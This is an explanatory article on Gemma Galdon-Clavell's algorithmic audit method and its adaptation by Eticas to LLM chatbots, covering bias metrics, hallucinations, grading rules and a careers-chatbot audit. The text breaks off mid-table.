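# Gemma Galdon-Clavell on generative AI and large language models since ChatGPT

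## Galdon-Clavell and the audit method she had when ChatGPT appeared

Gemma Galdon-Clavell (born 1976) is a Spanish technology policy analyst and the founder of Eticas, a company that inspects algorithms for bias and other harms. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, she has also commented on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. According to the notes to a 2021 podcast by Response-ability, she went from an interest in public spaces to a 2012 doctorate on surveillance, security and urban policy, and then to Eticas. She founded it in 2012, according to Eticas Foundation's *Investigating AI Where It Actually Lives*, and added a non-profit arm in 2023. Mozilla, which honoured her in 2024, lists the United Nations, the OECD and the European Commission among the bodies she advises, and describes Eticas.ai as "venture-backed". The OECD's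 speaker profile *Gemma Galdon Clavell* calls the Algorithmic Audit Eticas's "flagship product", so she has a commercial interest in audits, the remedy she most often recommends.

### Scoring people and producing text

She developed her method around automated decision-making systems, which score, rank or sort people for a set purpose. A typical example is a bank's credit model, which takes in facts about an applicant, such as income and past debts, and returns a number or a yes or no. The bank can later see who repaid, so an auditor can count the model's mistakes and compare them between men and women, or between ethnic groups.

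A large language model (LLM), the core of a chatbot like ChatGPT, works differently. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025) describes how one is built and used. Software splits very large amounts of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into numbers that place related words such as "king" and "queen" close together. In training, the model predicts the next token, a formula measures the error, and the software adjusts the model's internal values to reduce it. This cycle repeats thousands or millions of times. Developers then tune the model with further examples and human feedback, because it is not very useful after the initial training alone. When a user types a question, the model builds its reply one token at a time, each depending on the text so far.

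A large language model produces text, often with no single correct version to compare it against. The same model can draft an email, summarise a contract or rank job applicants, depending on how people use it.

### A checklist for inspectors

The most detailed account of Galdon-Clavell's method from this period is *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon-Clavell, 2023), a document for regulators. It combines her own audit procedure with long lists of questions for inspectors, most of them tied to an article of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national privacy authorities work together, took her on as an outside expert at the initiative of the Spanish authority. The board notes on its project page, *AI Auditing*, that the work does not necessarily reflect its official position.

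She submitted the checklist in January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. The board published it only on 27 June 2024, together with her proposals for "AI leaflets" and "algo-scores", according to Mondaq's *The European Data Protection Board Published the Results of the AI Auditing Project*. Her approach predates ChatGPT. On 8 November 2022, three weeks before the launch, Eticas held a conference on auditing in Barcelona. Computer Weekly's *Scrutinising AI requires holistic, end-to-end system audits* quoted her there describing much the same method, an inquiry that runs from the choice of training data to the point where a person handles the algorithm's decision.

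### Why the model itself gets the least attention

Galdon-Clavell divides the life of a machine-learning system into three stages. Pre-processing covers the data and the training of the algorithm. In-processing is when the trained model takes in a case and infers a result. Post-processing covers what people do with the result and what happens to the person concerned. Most of her audit deals with the data and the decision made using the result. She argues that the data come from "complex and imperfect individuals and societies", and that the results are used in organisations that are no less complex. A model with excellent accuracy figures can therefore still do harm once it is in use.

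In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand...* (2024), Galdon-Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders describe an employer who hires 50 of 100 male candidates and 1 of 2 female candidates. Both groups are hired at the same rate, so the employer passes the test in New York City's law on bias audits. An auditor who looks only at those rates would not find out why only two women applied.

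The same paper reports a trial on 1994 US census data, using a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Three existing methods found gaps between groups in the model's predictions. Eticas's checks also showed that men and white people were over-represented in the training data, and that the gap between groups was wider in the training labels than in the predictions. These findings raise the question of whether anyone should have trained a model on that data. The trial is a company's demonstration of its own product. It also compares 1994 records with recent population figures, so some of the ethnic mismatch may be due to demographic change.

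Other auditors report similar findings. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, said in Barcelona that most of the risk his firm finds arises where people interact with the algorithm. Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, drew on a decade of audit practice in Latin America, Africa and Asia Pacific and found models scoring populations absent from their training data, and bias that persisted after developers removed protected attributes such as race or sex.

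### From model card to report

An audit begins with a model card, a form on which the auditor gathers what the developers know about their system: its version and owner, its purpose, where the training data came from, which variables count towards a decision, how results differ between protected groups, and how someone can contest a result. The auditor also records which supporting documents exist, such as an impact assessment, and asks for a justification where one is missing. Gaps seem to be normal. "People don't document why things are done," Galdon-Clavell said in Barcelona, so the auditor sees a finished model without the reasoning behind it.

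The auditor uses the card to draft a system map, which the developers complete and correct. The map distinguishes between the model, the system and the process. In a transport app, the model predicts demand and adjusts prices, while the system is the whole app, including its data feeds and screens. The process is the path a single case takes from entering the workflow to the decision and its use. At this step, inspectors check whether the developers documented the intended purpose in words and numbers, defined the contexts in which nobody should rely on the tool, and weighed it against options that carry less risk for people's rights.

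The auditor next looks for what the checklist calls moments and sources of bias. A moment is a point at which distortion can enter. The checklist has eight: world to data, data to population, population to sample, sample to variables, variables to patterns, patterns to predictions, predictions to decisions, and decisions back to the world. A source is the kind of distortion, such as label bias (the system learns from a poor stand-in for what matters) or automation bias (people defer to the machine). Galdon-Clavell complains that most studies consider only historical bias and the aggregation of different groups.

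*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a well-known case of distortion early in the chain, an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict future costs, not medical need. The calculations were sound enough, but cost was the wrong label because hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

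Bias testing, the fourth step, is where the statistics come in. The checklist includes a short version for inspectors who cannot work through every moment and source: define the protected groups, compare the system's output with a benchmark or with known correct answers, examine the training data, and calculate fairness metrics. Galdon-Clavell suggests starting with two. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which two groups receive some outcome, then

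risk difference = p₁ − p₂

risk ratio = p₁ / p₂

If an employer's software shortlists 30 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women, the risk difference is 15 percentage points and the risk ratio is 2. The two measures can lead to different verdicts on the same predictions. In the census trial, the model passed IBM's fairness toolkit on the difference between ethnic groups, about 7 points, but failed on the ratio, 1.56. Those figures imply rates of roughly 20 and 13 per cent. Galdon-Clavell sets no pass mark for either measure. Under her method, the auditor takes up any inconsistency with the developers, which leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement.

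The adversarial audit is optional, though she highly recommends it for high-risk systems. The auditor works from outside, collecting evidence of how the system affects people once it is running. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum define the main techniques in *Community-led AI Audits*. Scraping means sending a platform repeated queries under different conditions and keeping the results. Sock puppets are fake users that the auditor creates with chosen characteristics to see how the system treats them. In crowdsourcing, real users donate records of their own use. The auditor can check this evidence against what the developers said, and in Barcelona she offered the adversarial audit as a way to expose audits that were mere box-ticking. It can also stand alone when a regulator or an affected community has no access to the system, a situation addressed in Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide*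 (2023).

The audit produces three kinds of report. An internal report sets out the problems and the fixes, and the company may keep it private. A public report describes the system, the method, the improvements and a timetable for follow-up audits. Periodic reports then track whether the developers have kept testing. Galdon-Clavell writes that, unlike financial auditors, algorithmic auditors propose solutions and monitor whether the client carries them out. This helps the client, but it also means that the auditor reports on the success of its own advice.

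### Where a chatbot strains the method

The checklist covers natural language processing, the handling of human language by software, as well as ranking and image recognition. But Galdon-Clavell wrote the method for systems that "make decisions on individuals or groups based on known data sources". A language model that an employer uses to sort CVs meets at least the first part of that description. A general chatbot that drafts letters and answers questions usually doesn't make such decisions, and an outside auditor has little chance of knowing its data sources.

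The data problem is the hardest to overcome. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that outside researchers and auditors could not get adequate documentation of the training data for any state-of-the-art model, and that little was public even for Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model would have to leave much of the model card blank. The 2024 version of the method, by Galdon-Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, needs still more information, since they assume that the client can supply the training data with each person's protected attributes, the correct label and the model's prediction.

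Full access would not settle the matter either. A bank can delete the gender column from a table of loan applicants, but text isn't organized in columns. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Removing "Portugal" leaves a sentence that no longer makes sense, and replacing it with "a country" hides the point, which is that Alice could speak the language in Brazil. Language models can also guess an author's age, location and gender from ordinary writing.

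Risk difference and risk ratio also need an outcome that an auditor can count, such as whether a candidate was shortlisted. A paragraph of advice about housing benefit has no such outcome until the auditor decides what to count, perhaps whether the reply mentions a payment the person is entitled to. The checklist's questions on error rates likewise concern false positives and false negatives, which are classification mistakes. A hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact, fits neither category well.

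The problem of purpose is more manageable. Nobody can document the intended use of a bare general-purpose model in the detail the checklist requires, and Anthis and colleagues argue that no such model can be fair across every combination of population and use. But they recommend evaluating models in a specific context, which is close to what Galdon-Clavell was already asking for. A benefits office that puts a chatbot on its website has a purpose, a public and a staff, so a system map would suit it quite well. The adversarial techniques would too, since an auditor can question a chatbot under invented identities without seeing its training data. In 2026, Eticas released a method specifically for language models.

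### The limit she concedes

Galdon-Clavell acknowledges a weakness that applies to audits of any AI system, not only chatbots. An audit starts from an existing system, she writes, so it gives nobody a reason to ask "whether a system should exist in the first place". Her audit questions reduce this problem slightly, because inspectors must look for the developers' reasons for using AI at all, and a system cannot pass unless its developers have dealt with proportionality. But developers can document their reasons well even when the system is a bad idea.

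At the Barcelona conference, Jennifer Cobbe, a researcher at Cambridge, said that even the best-intentioned audit cannot repair an inherently harmful system, and that a democratic society has to forbid some things outright. Ragnedda and Ruiu similarly object that audits that begin after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy "with impressive technical documentation". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, goes further and warns that audits can entrench the industry's power and distract from structural remedies. Galdon-Clavell took a milder position in 2022, calling auditing an important tool but one among several. A public office could use her kind of report to compare two suppliers' chatbots without learning whether a clerk would serve people better.

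## Deciding whether to use a chatbot: her claims about errors, training data and hype

Galdon-Clavell wants businesses to "think long and hard" about whether AI is the best solution to their problems and to invest in auditing, according to the summary of her views in Euronews' video *The Big Question* (12 February 2024).

Her comments on chatbots are scattered. Two podcasts discuss chatbots most directly, but their published notes are summaries written by the shows and don't quote her. Her quoted remarks are mostly about AI or algorithms in general, and some of the most pointed predate ChatGPT.

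### Errors and invented facts

In December 2023 the Spanish newspaper El País quoted her in the headline of an interview, "Artificial intelligence is of very poor quality". La Vanguardia had used a similar quotation from her as a headline in January 2021, "Artificial intelligence is not very intelligent", so her low opinion of the technology predates ChatGPT. There is less evidence of her views on language models in particular. The notes to *AI Safety Auditing* (2024), a Wings podcast episode released on 3 September, mention hallucinations only as something a well-chosen model can minimise.

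The complaint has a sound technical basis. The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), explains that traditional software follows rules people wrote, while a generative model responds using statistical patterns in the text it has processed. Someone might ask a chatbot where a certain person was born. If the training text gives the answer thousands of times, the right town is by far the most likely continuation. If the person appears in only a handful of documents, the model may have learned what such an answer looks like (a town, probably in the right country) without learning which town. It can then name a plausible but wrong town in the same fluent prose as a correct answer, with nothing to warn the reader.

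Developers can train a model to admit ignorance, but it will then sometimes fail to answer when it should. Rada (2024), who interviewed the computer scientist Jordi Torres for the Spanish news agency SINC, recounts that ChatGPT failed to identify Torres from its data. Torres is a professor at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia and an adviser to Spain's national supercomputing centre.

A buyer therefore has to weigh false answers against missing ones. Imagine two chatbots and 100 test questions. The first answers everything and gets 80 right. The second declines 30 questions, gets 65 right and 5 wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0, and a false answer costs k points, then

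first chatbot = 80 − 20k

second chatbot = 65 − 5k

The cautious chatbot is the better choice whenever k is greater than 1, meaning that a false answer does more harm than a right one does good. A shop that recommends lamps might set k quite low. A benefits office should set it much higher, because a wrong answer could cost someone a month's rent.

The judgment in the El País headline applied to the AI of 2023. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a buyer in 2026 needs new tests of the versions now on sale.

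Even an up-to-date error rate for a chatbot is of little use unless the benefits office also knows how often its clerks and leaflets are wrong. If clerks misstate the rules in one call out of ten, a chatbot that is wrong one time in twenty would be an improvement, as long as its mistakes do no more harm than theirs.

### Training on scraped text

Her clearest statement about data is in *Eticas Foundation*, a September 2023 profile from Arizona State University. She said that marginalised groups see their reduced chances in the offline world "reproduced and often reinforced in data dynamics". She was talking about algorithms generally, and the profile's examples are face recognition and credit checks, but language models also reproduce and often reinforce these disadvantages.

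A model reproduces an imbalance in its training text when it learns the pattern accurately. If 70 per cent of the sentences about engineers use "he", the model will rate "he" as the more likely word. It can also reinforce the imbalance when it writes. A program that picks words in proportion to their probability will use "he" about 70 per cent of the time, but one that always picks the most likely word will use it every time, without anyone having intended this.

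*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on AI hype among researchers, likewise attributes language models' bias against certain groups largely to text scraped from the internet. It adds that early tests, from 2022, found the problem even in models with safeguards, such as ChatGPT. In October 2025 Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, commented for Science Media Centre España on a newer study, which found that Google and language models such as ChatGPT represent women as younger and less experienced than men, most markedly in high-status professions.

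This matters to an employer who uses a chatbot only for drafting. Someone who asks for a profile of the ideal finance director could get a description that fits an older man, even though the request mentioned neither age nor sex. Her claim about biased data has the best support of all her claims about these systems. The 2025 findings don't give a rate for the models on sale at the end of 2026, so a buyer would still need to test the version on offer.

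Scraping also raises a legal question. She discussed "the ethics and legality of ChatGPT", and of every other system that scrapes the internet, with the podcast host Kevin Macnish in ITSPmagazine's *A conversation with Gemma Galdon Clavell, founder and CEO of Eticas*. The undated notes list this topic, along with the GDPR and safeguards for language models, but don't give her answers, so they don't show whether she considers ChatGPT unlawful.

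Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data, must normally tell people what it is doing, and must deal with requests to correct or delete what it holds. Scrapers that collect training data copy forum posts and local news stories without contacting the people named in them. After training, information about a person is spread across the model's internal values, so there is no separate record to delete, as there would be in a customer database. The developer can drop the page from the next training run or block the name in replies, but neither step removes the information from the model already in use.

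None of this makes scraping illegal in itself. The law lets companies rely on their "legitimate interests" unless the rights and interests of the people concerned outweigh them, and much of the argument is about whether they do.

### Science fiction and the sales pitch

According to the Wings notes, listeners will hear "What's Sci Fi and What's Real" in AI, including its limitations and opportunities. The notes don't specify which claims she put on which side. Three years earlier, at a seminar on gender and algorithmic justice, she had said that the complexity humans see "is science fiction for artificial intelligence", according to La Marea's *hasta que punto necesitamos o queremos usar algoritmos para cambiar el mundo* (2021). She objected to using very simple algorithms in very complex settings, and argued that the same system cannot measure the efficiency of supermarket staff and also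 serve a court or a school.

This is out of date as a statement about technology, because one language model can now draft a supermarket rota, summarise a court file and explain fractions to a child. But she was talking about measuring and judging people, and courts and supermarkets still have different standards for a good result.

Other critics of the period went further than she did. David Gray Widder and Mar Hicks used the history of earlier technology bubbles to warn about this one. In *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, they described businesses rushing to become AI businesses, some adding "AI" to their names to raise their share price. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions* called language models "perhaps of limited practical utility". Galdon-Clavell's own organisation, Eticas Foundation, was more hopeful and says it is convinced that "the best AI is yet to come".

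That was the better bet, because language models kept improving quickly. It was a mistake to put off the whole subject in 2024 because AI seemed mostly hype.

Her advice to buyers largely holds up despite this, because it doesn't depend on progress being slow. The subtitle of the Euronews video, "If AI is the solution, what is the problem?", is a fair question about a brilliant system too. A firm may buy a chatbot because its rivals have one, or because a demonstration went well with questions the seller had picked, but neither is evidence that its customers will get their parcels sooner.

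In *AI Snake Oil*, a book excerpted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguished the technology from the product. They called generative AI's progress "genuine and remarkable" but the product "immature, unreliable, and prone to misuse". They were cautiously optimistic about generative AI in the long run, and they separated it from predictive AI, the kind that scores people, which Galdon-Clavell had spent her career inspecting. Her general remarks about AI may therefore be too harsh when applied to chatbots.

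### Keeping people in charge

According to the Wings notes, AI excels at finding patterns in medical images and policing, but human expertise and decision-making are "irreplaceable", and AI should complement human judgment. This could be a measurable claim that people make better decisions, or a value judgment that people ought to make certain decisions however well a machine does.

The notes recommend that people work alongside the AI, and some arithmetic shows when that makes the results more accurate. Let a be the share of cases the system gets right on its own. A reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers but spoils a share s of its right ones. Then

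accuracy after review = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

and review improves on the system alone only if

c / s > a / (1 − a)

A reviewer makes a system that is right half the time more accurate if they correct a larger share of its wrong answers than they spoil of its right ones. If the system is right 80 per cent of the time, the share corrected has to be more than four times the share spoiled. A doctor might manage that, since it is often easier to spot a mistake than to find the answer unaided, but a tired clerk who approves hundreds of chatbot replies a day probably won't. As models improve, an employer who wants human review to increase accuracy has to choose reviewers more carefully and give them more time.

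The other reading is closer to her own words. She told Arizona State University that it is crucial to "automate processes but not democracy or values", and that if the public sector relies on automated decisions, their fairness and trustworthiness will affect how its institutions work and how people see them. Her background in public-sector systems helps explain this emphasis. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, she discussed her foundation's audit of VioGén, the Spanish police's risk tool for domestic violence cases, in Renaissance Numérique's *Actors’ views* (2022).

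Higher accuracy doesn't refute this argument, because someone who loses a benefit may want a reason from an official with the power to change the decision, even if a machine would have been right more often. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that gives opening hours or rewrites a letter in plain language, where nobody's rights are at stake and the user can see the result. It also leaves unclear where such tasks end and real decisions begin. For example, if a chatbot wrongly tells someone they don't qualify, they may not apply, and then no official will see the case.

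### Small models for one job

Her most practical claim, that small, tailored models "can be more effective for specific applications", is also the least documented. According to the Wings notes, such models offer better performance, less bias and fewer hallucinations. The notes cite no comparison, and "can" allows that a large model may do better in some cases.

There are good reasons to think it is sometimes true. A team that trains a small model on 20,000 past enquiries can read a decent sample of them and remove the bad ones, which no one can do with a large part of the web. A narrow job can also limit what the system can produce. If a benefits office only needs to send each enquiry to one of twelve departments, a small classifier will sometimes choose the wrong one, but it can't make up a department or a payment. Staff can also test a larger share of the likely questions before launch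 when the job is narrower.

Small, tailored models also have drawbacks. A small model has usually learned from less text, so it may misunderstand a misspelt question, or one that mixes Catalan and Spanish, when a large model would understand it. Tailored data can also be worse than general data. A model trained on one company's hiring decisions learns that company's prejudices in concentrated form, as one would expect from Galdon-Clavell's own account of bias.

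A model's size and its tailoring are separate choices. A buyer can restrict a large model to one task, or use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model draws on a chosen set of documents when it answers. With RAG, the buyer controls the source material and keeps the large model's command of language. The model can still misread a document, and it still has any biases it learned in training.

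The sensible course is to run the candidates on the same real enquiries and compare the results, but finding no false answers in a test does not prove that the error rate is zero. If staff check 200 representative answers and find none that are false, the true rate could still be about 1.5 per cent, using the statisticians' rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of trials. At 10,000 enquiries a month, that would be 150 false answers.

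### What a buyer would ask

The questions below apply her advice to buying a chatbot. The wording is not hers, and the points about false answers, reviewers' time and trial runs follow from the arguments above.

- What problem do we have, and how well do our staff, our website or a simple form deal with it today?
- Do we need a system that writes text, or would one that chooses from a fixed list be enough?
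- What happens to a person who gets a false answer, and how would we find out?
- What can the supplier document about the training data, and what does it do when someone asks for a correction or deletion?
- Do the answers change when the same enquiry comes from a woman, an older person or someone with a foreign name?
- Which decisions stay with a named employee, and does that person have the time and authority to overrule the system?
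- Has a smaller or more restricted system had a fair trial on our own enquiries?
- Who will audit the chatbot, and who pays for another look when the supplier changes the model?

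## How to audit a system built on a large language model

Eticas' *AI Audit Leaflet* (2026), a working draft dated 12 March, sets out how the company would test a chatbot and summarise the results in a short label with grades from A to E. It builds on the leaflet proposal that Galdon-Clavell wrote for the EDPB in 2023, but it carries only the company's name, so its rules may not all be hers. On 9 May Eticas posted an unfinished revision that adds detail but leaves the grading rules unchanged.

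### Why the auditor tests the deployed system

Under this method, the auditor of a language model tests only the deployed system, which is the model together with the instructions, documents and interface through which people use it. The auditor gathers evidence from enquiries they have prepared and from logs of real conversations. Studying the underlying model and its data is an optional extension if the auditor can get access. For systems that score people, the auditor instead follows a problem from the training data through the model to its results in use.

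This is a big but sensible change from the 2023 checklist, which asked for details of training data that a company renting a model can't supply.

A company that builds a chatbot normally writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that take precedence over what the user types. The model's maker may add its own instructions, which the company can't see. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues (2025) compared six commercial models and found that they treated 50 demographic groups differently depending on whether a group's name appeared in the system prompt or in the user's message. They argue that audits must cover system prompts.

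The prompt can have a large effect. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) tested a language model by having it write career essays about male and female subjects. Under a biased prompt, 74 per cent of the essays gave the subject an occupation stereotypical of their gender, compared with 35 per cent under a neutral prompt. An auditor who tested only the model alone, without the prompt, would have missed most of this effect.

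### From a test case to a severity score

The auditor designs test cases for the chatbot's own field, runs them and reduces the results to a number. This can be a rate (the share of answers that pass), a ratio (one group's rate divided by another's) or a variance (how far the answers change when the wording does). Eticas has five core metrics for language models, two for fairness and three for reliability:

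- Stereotype association is the tendency to link groups with attributes, such as women with certain occupations. The auditor submits matched cases that differ only in the group.
- Demographic parity concerns whether outputs are proportional across groups. A ratio of 1 means equal rates.
- Factual accuracy is the share of claims that hold up against authoritative sources. This gives hallucinations the place they lacked in the 2023 checklist.
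- Manipulation rate concerns outputs that unduly persuade, coerce or deceive. An answer can be accurate and still manipulative, for example if it lists only the true facts that favour one product.
- Prompt sensitivity is how much the output changes when the auditor rephrases the question.

The auditor can also split any metric by group, for instance to see whether a chatbot makes more factual errors when it answers older people.

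Eticas's metric names can be misleading. Its mock-up leaflet with fictional figures lists a manipulation rate of 98 per cent, meaning that 98 per cent of outputs were free of undue persuasion. A high figure is therefore good, although for prompt sensitivity a low one is. In a second sample, which uses synthetic data for a talent-assessment tool, Eticas replaces this metric with "manipulation resistance", which concerns candidates trying to trick the system. Readers comparing the leaflets could easily mistake the two metrics for the same one.

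Next, the auditor compares each result with a threshold and converts it into a severity score from 0 (best) to 5 (worst). In the May revision, a result that clears the threshold by more than a set margin scores 0 or 1, one within the margin on either side scores 2 or 3, and one that misses by more than the margin scores 4 or 5. Suppose the threshold for demographic parity is 0.80 and the margin is 0.05, both invented figures. A ratio of 0.90 would score 0 or 1, 0.78 would score 2 or 3, and 0.70 would score 4 or 5.

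A lot depends on where Eticas sets its thresholds, and it has published very few of them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) gives them in full for one risk, the leaking of personal data. If a user enters someone's email address and the model later reveals it to another person, severity 5 starts at a leak rate of 60 per cent. For personal data that the model memorised in training, it starts at 30 per cent, because the user did nothing to expose the data and does not know that the model holds it.

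They apply the scale to published results for GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023. It leaked no addresses when asked directly, 51 per cent after the testers had shown it one example of a leak, and 84 per cent after three examples. These results score 1, 4 and 5 for severity. An average of 45 per cent would have hidden the important finding that leaks rose sharply after a single example. The figures are too old to apply to current chatbots. They also come from a benchmark run on a model, and the paper warns that deployed systems behave differently from benchmarks. The paper describes the exercise as a proxy for a live audit, and the rest of the calibration is private.

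Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. The May revision therefore has the auditor repeat such tests and record the worst run. This guards against a lucky pass, but it makes the score depend on the number of runs. If a chatbot has a 10 per cent chance of failing in any one run, an auditor who does 3 runs will record a failure 27 per cent of the time, and one who does 20 runs will do so 88 per cent of the time. Eticas plans to set a minimum number of runs and has the auditor report the actual number. Two chatbots' scores are comparable only if they were tested with a similar number of runs.

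The revision also makes the auditor state how many prompts a test used. An accuracy of 94 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on 50 prompts and about 0.7 on 5,000.

### From severity scores to a grade

Each leaflet has grades for five areas: fairness, reliability, privacy, security and governance. Besides the metrics, the auditor can score documents and make judgements, such as whether a plan for handling incidents is adequate, on the same scale from 0 to 5. To grade an area, the auditor goes down this list and stops at the first rule that fits:

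- E if any score is 5 and at least half the scores are 3 or more
- D if any score is 5, or at least half are 4 or more
- C if any score is 4, or at least half are 3 or more
- A if no score is above 2 and fewer than half are 2 or more
- B in all other cases

The table uses invented scores to show what happens if the auditor scores only the core metrics. One metric in the area has the score in the left column, and the others have 0.

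| Score of the one flawed metric | Fairness (2 metrics) | Reliability (3 metrics) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | D | C |
| 5 | E | D |

Fairness has two scores and reliability has three, so a single bad score lowers the fairness grade more. One 3 gives fairness a C because it is half of the scores. In reliability, one 3 is only a third of the scores, which is too few for a C but still rules out an A, so the grade is a B. One 5 gives fairness an E because it is both the worst result and half of all results. Reliability gets a D because its other two scores are clean.

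The same fault therefore lowers the fairness grade by one more step than the reliability grade, only because fairness has fewer metrics. Real audits should include more checks, which would reduce the problem but also give companies a way to get a better label. Adding one easy check to fairness would turn the C into a B and the E into a D. Further easy checks would not raise the D, because a single 5 rules out any better grade.

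Eticas chose to count bad scores rather than average them because an average would let good results offset a severe one. Scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 average only 2, but they earn a D under the rules. (The May revision mistakenly gives the average as 1.4.) Eticas has put off a final choice until it has data from real audits.

In July, Galdon Clavell and colleagues described a somewhat different procedure, in which the worst severity alone sets the grade for each risk and a separate flag records whether the problem is isolated, focal or systemic. The leak example gets an E and a "systemic" flag. This is clearer because readers can see how bad the worst finding was without working out how many other checks there were. The auditor adjusts for breadth only when combining several risks into one area, and the paper doesn't give the formula.

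### The audit of a careers chatbot

Eticas illustrates its draft with a December 2025 audit of Career Scoops, a careers chatbot for school pupils. The chatbot is built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and uses RAG to draw on US government data about occupations.

The auditors measured the tone of the chatbot's answers and compared groups with the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group's scores tend to be higher. They found no significant differences by gender, age or location. They also read a selection of answers and noticed what they called "essential trait" language, which subtly implied that everyone in a given career needs certain traits. A shy pupil who reads that lawyers must be outgoing might rule out law.

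Eticas acknowledges that nobody compared the careers the chatbot recommended to each group. The chatbot could have suggested nursing to girls and engineering to boys in the same warm tone, and the test would not have detected it. For a careers service, the recommendations matter more than the tone, so the audit offers little reassurance about fairness.

The draft proposes factorial vignettes as a better test. The auditor writes student profiles that are identical except for gender or race, submits them to the deployed chatbot and compares the careers it recommends. This shows whether the lists overlap and whether girls get a narrower range than boys with the same interests. The auditor would also use the chatbot's logs to compare the recommendations it gave real pupils.

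Eticas doesn't say how to calculate the overlap. One option is to divide the number of careers on both lists by the number on at least one. If a girl's profile yields nurse, teacher, vet and biologist, and a boy's yields engineer, surgeon, vet and biologist, the overlap is 2 out of 6, or 33 per cent. The auditor would need to submit each profile several times, because a chatbot may vary its list for the same pupil. If two runs of the girl's profile also overlap by only 33 per cent, the difference between the girl's and boy's lists is little evidence that the chatbot treats them differently.

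The results of a similar test in *Where Should I Study?* (2025) are a good reason to run this one. When versions of Llama and Google's Gemma recommended study programmes, they steered men towards engineering and women and transgender people towards social policy, even when the prompt stressed a strong background in engineering. Career Scoops adds its own instructions and data to Llama, so it may behave better or worse than the models tested.

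Comparing groups isn't enough on its own, however. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, the neutral prompt led the model to a stereotypically male default for men and women alike. A chatbot that did this would pass a test of equal treatment and still serve many pupils badly. The auditor should therefore also check each list against the pupil's stated interests, as the researchers did in *Where Should I Study?*

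The test also needs many profiles. To have a good chance of detecting that a chatbot recommends engineering to 50 per cent of boys and 40 per cent of girls, an auditor needs roughly 400 profiles per group. If the girls' figure is 45 per cent, the number rises to about 1,600. In the May revision, Eticas puts children's services in its high-stakes tier, which will have stricter thresholds, but it has not published them yet.

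### Faults in the shared model

Many chatbots run on the same few models, so auditing them one by one can be wasteful and can miss rare faults. If a model reveals someone's personal data in 1 of every 10,000 answers, an auditor who sends 1,000 prompts to one chatbot has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it happen. Sending 50,000 prompts to the model itself raises the chance to more than 99 per cent, and the finding would help every company that uses the model.

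*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for dealing with this, recommends audits at three levels. A governance audit examines the organisation that makes the model, including its procedures and who is accountable for failures. A model audit tests the model before anyone adapts it to a particular use. An application audit checks whether a finished product has a lawful purpose and how it affects people over time. The results of each audit inform the others. Application auditors check whether a product takes account of the model's known weaknesses, and their logs help the maker improve the model. The paper proposes making governance and model audits compulsory for all makers and using application audits more selectively. Eticas's method for language models instead emphasises application audits.

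The objection is stronger for some faults than for others. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing the model for general performance, robustness, truthfulness and how easily its training data can be extracted. But they consider discrimination hard to judge at that level, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the country, so they would assess it in applications, much as Eticas does. One example is a careers chatbot that steers girls away from engineering. By contrast, every application built on a model inherits the personal data the model has memorised.

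Others do test models directly for bias. In *Mind the Language Gap*, Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues (2025) presented a tool called MLA-BiTe and used it to test four models in six languages. They started with more than 300 question templates, each with gaps for groups such as men and women, and each paired with an expected unbiased answer. GPT-4o translated and rephrased the templates, and the team put the questions to the models in February 2025. The tests covered seven categories, including sexism, racism and ageism.

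GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, passing about 75 per cent of the tests, and Llama 3 405B did worst. The models generally did best in English and worst in Luxembourgish. Buscemi and colleagues note that GPT-4o may have benefited from having written the translations. They also had to discard answers that their software couldn't read. In one in seven batches of tests, these made up more than 10 per cent of the answers. Newer models have replaced all four, so the scores are out of date, but the approach is still useful. A public office in Barcelona could run such tests in Catalan before choosing a model, and then test the finished chatbot.

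Fairness tests need many queries, so *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors of the same model pool their queries. This would suit a widely used model better than a chatbot with a single auditor.

Doing both kinds of audit would be best, but they remain largely separate. According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), current work on language models concentrates either on the models' capabilities or on applications in particular fields, and auditors still have limited access to some components. Both kinds of audit can easily miss a fault that arises from combining a model with an application, such as a harmless model update that clashes with a company's old instructions.

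### What each level of access allows

Eticas's optional extension would run the same tests on the bare model and on the finished chatbot to connect the two. How much this reveals depends on the auditor's access to the model.

| Access to the model | What the auditor can do | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, on the auditor's or client's own computers | Compare the bare model with the finished chatbot | What the original training data contained, unless the maker discloses it |
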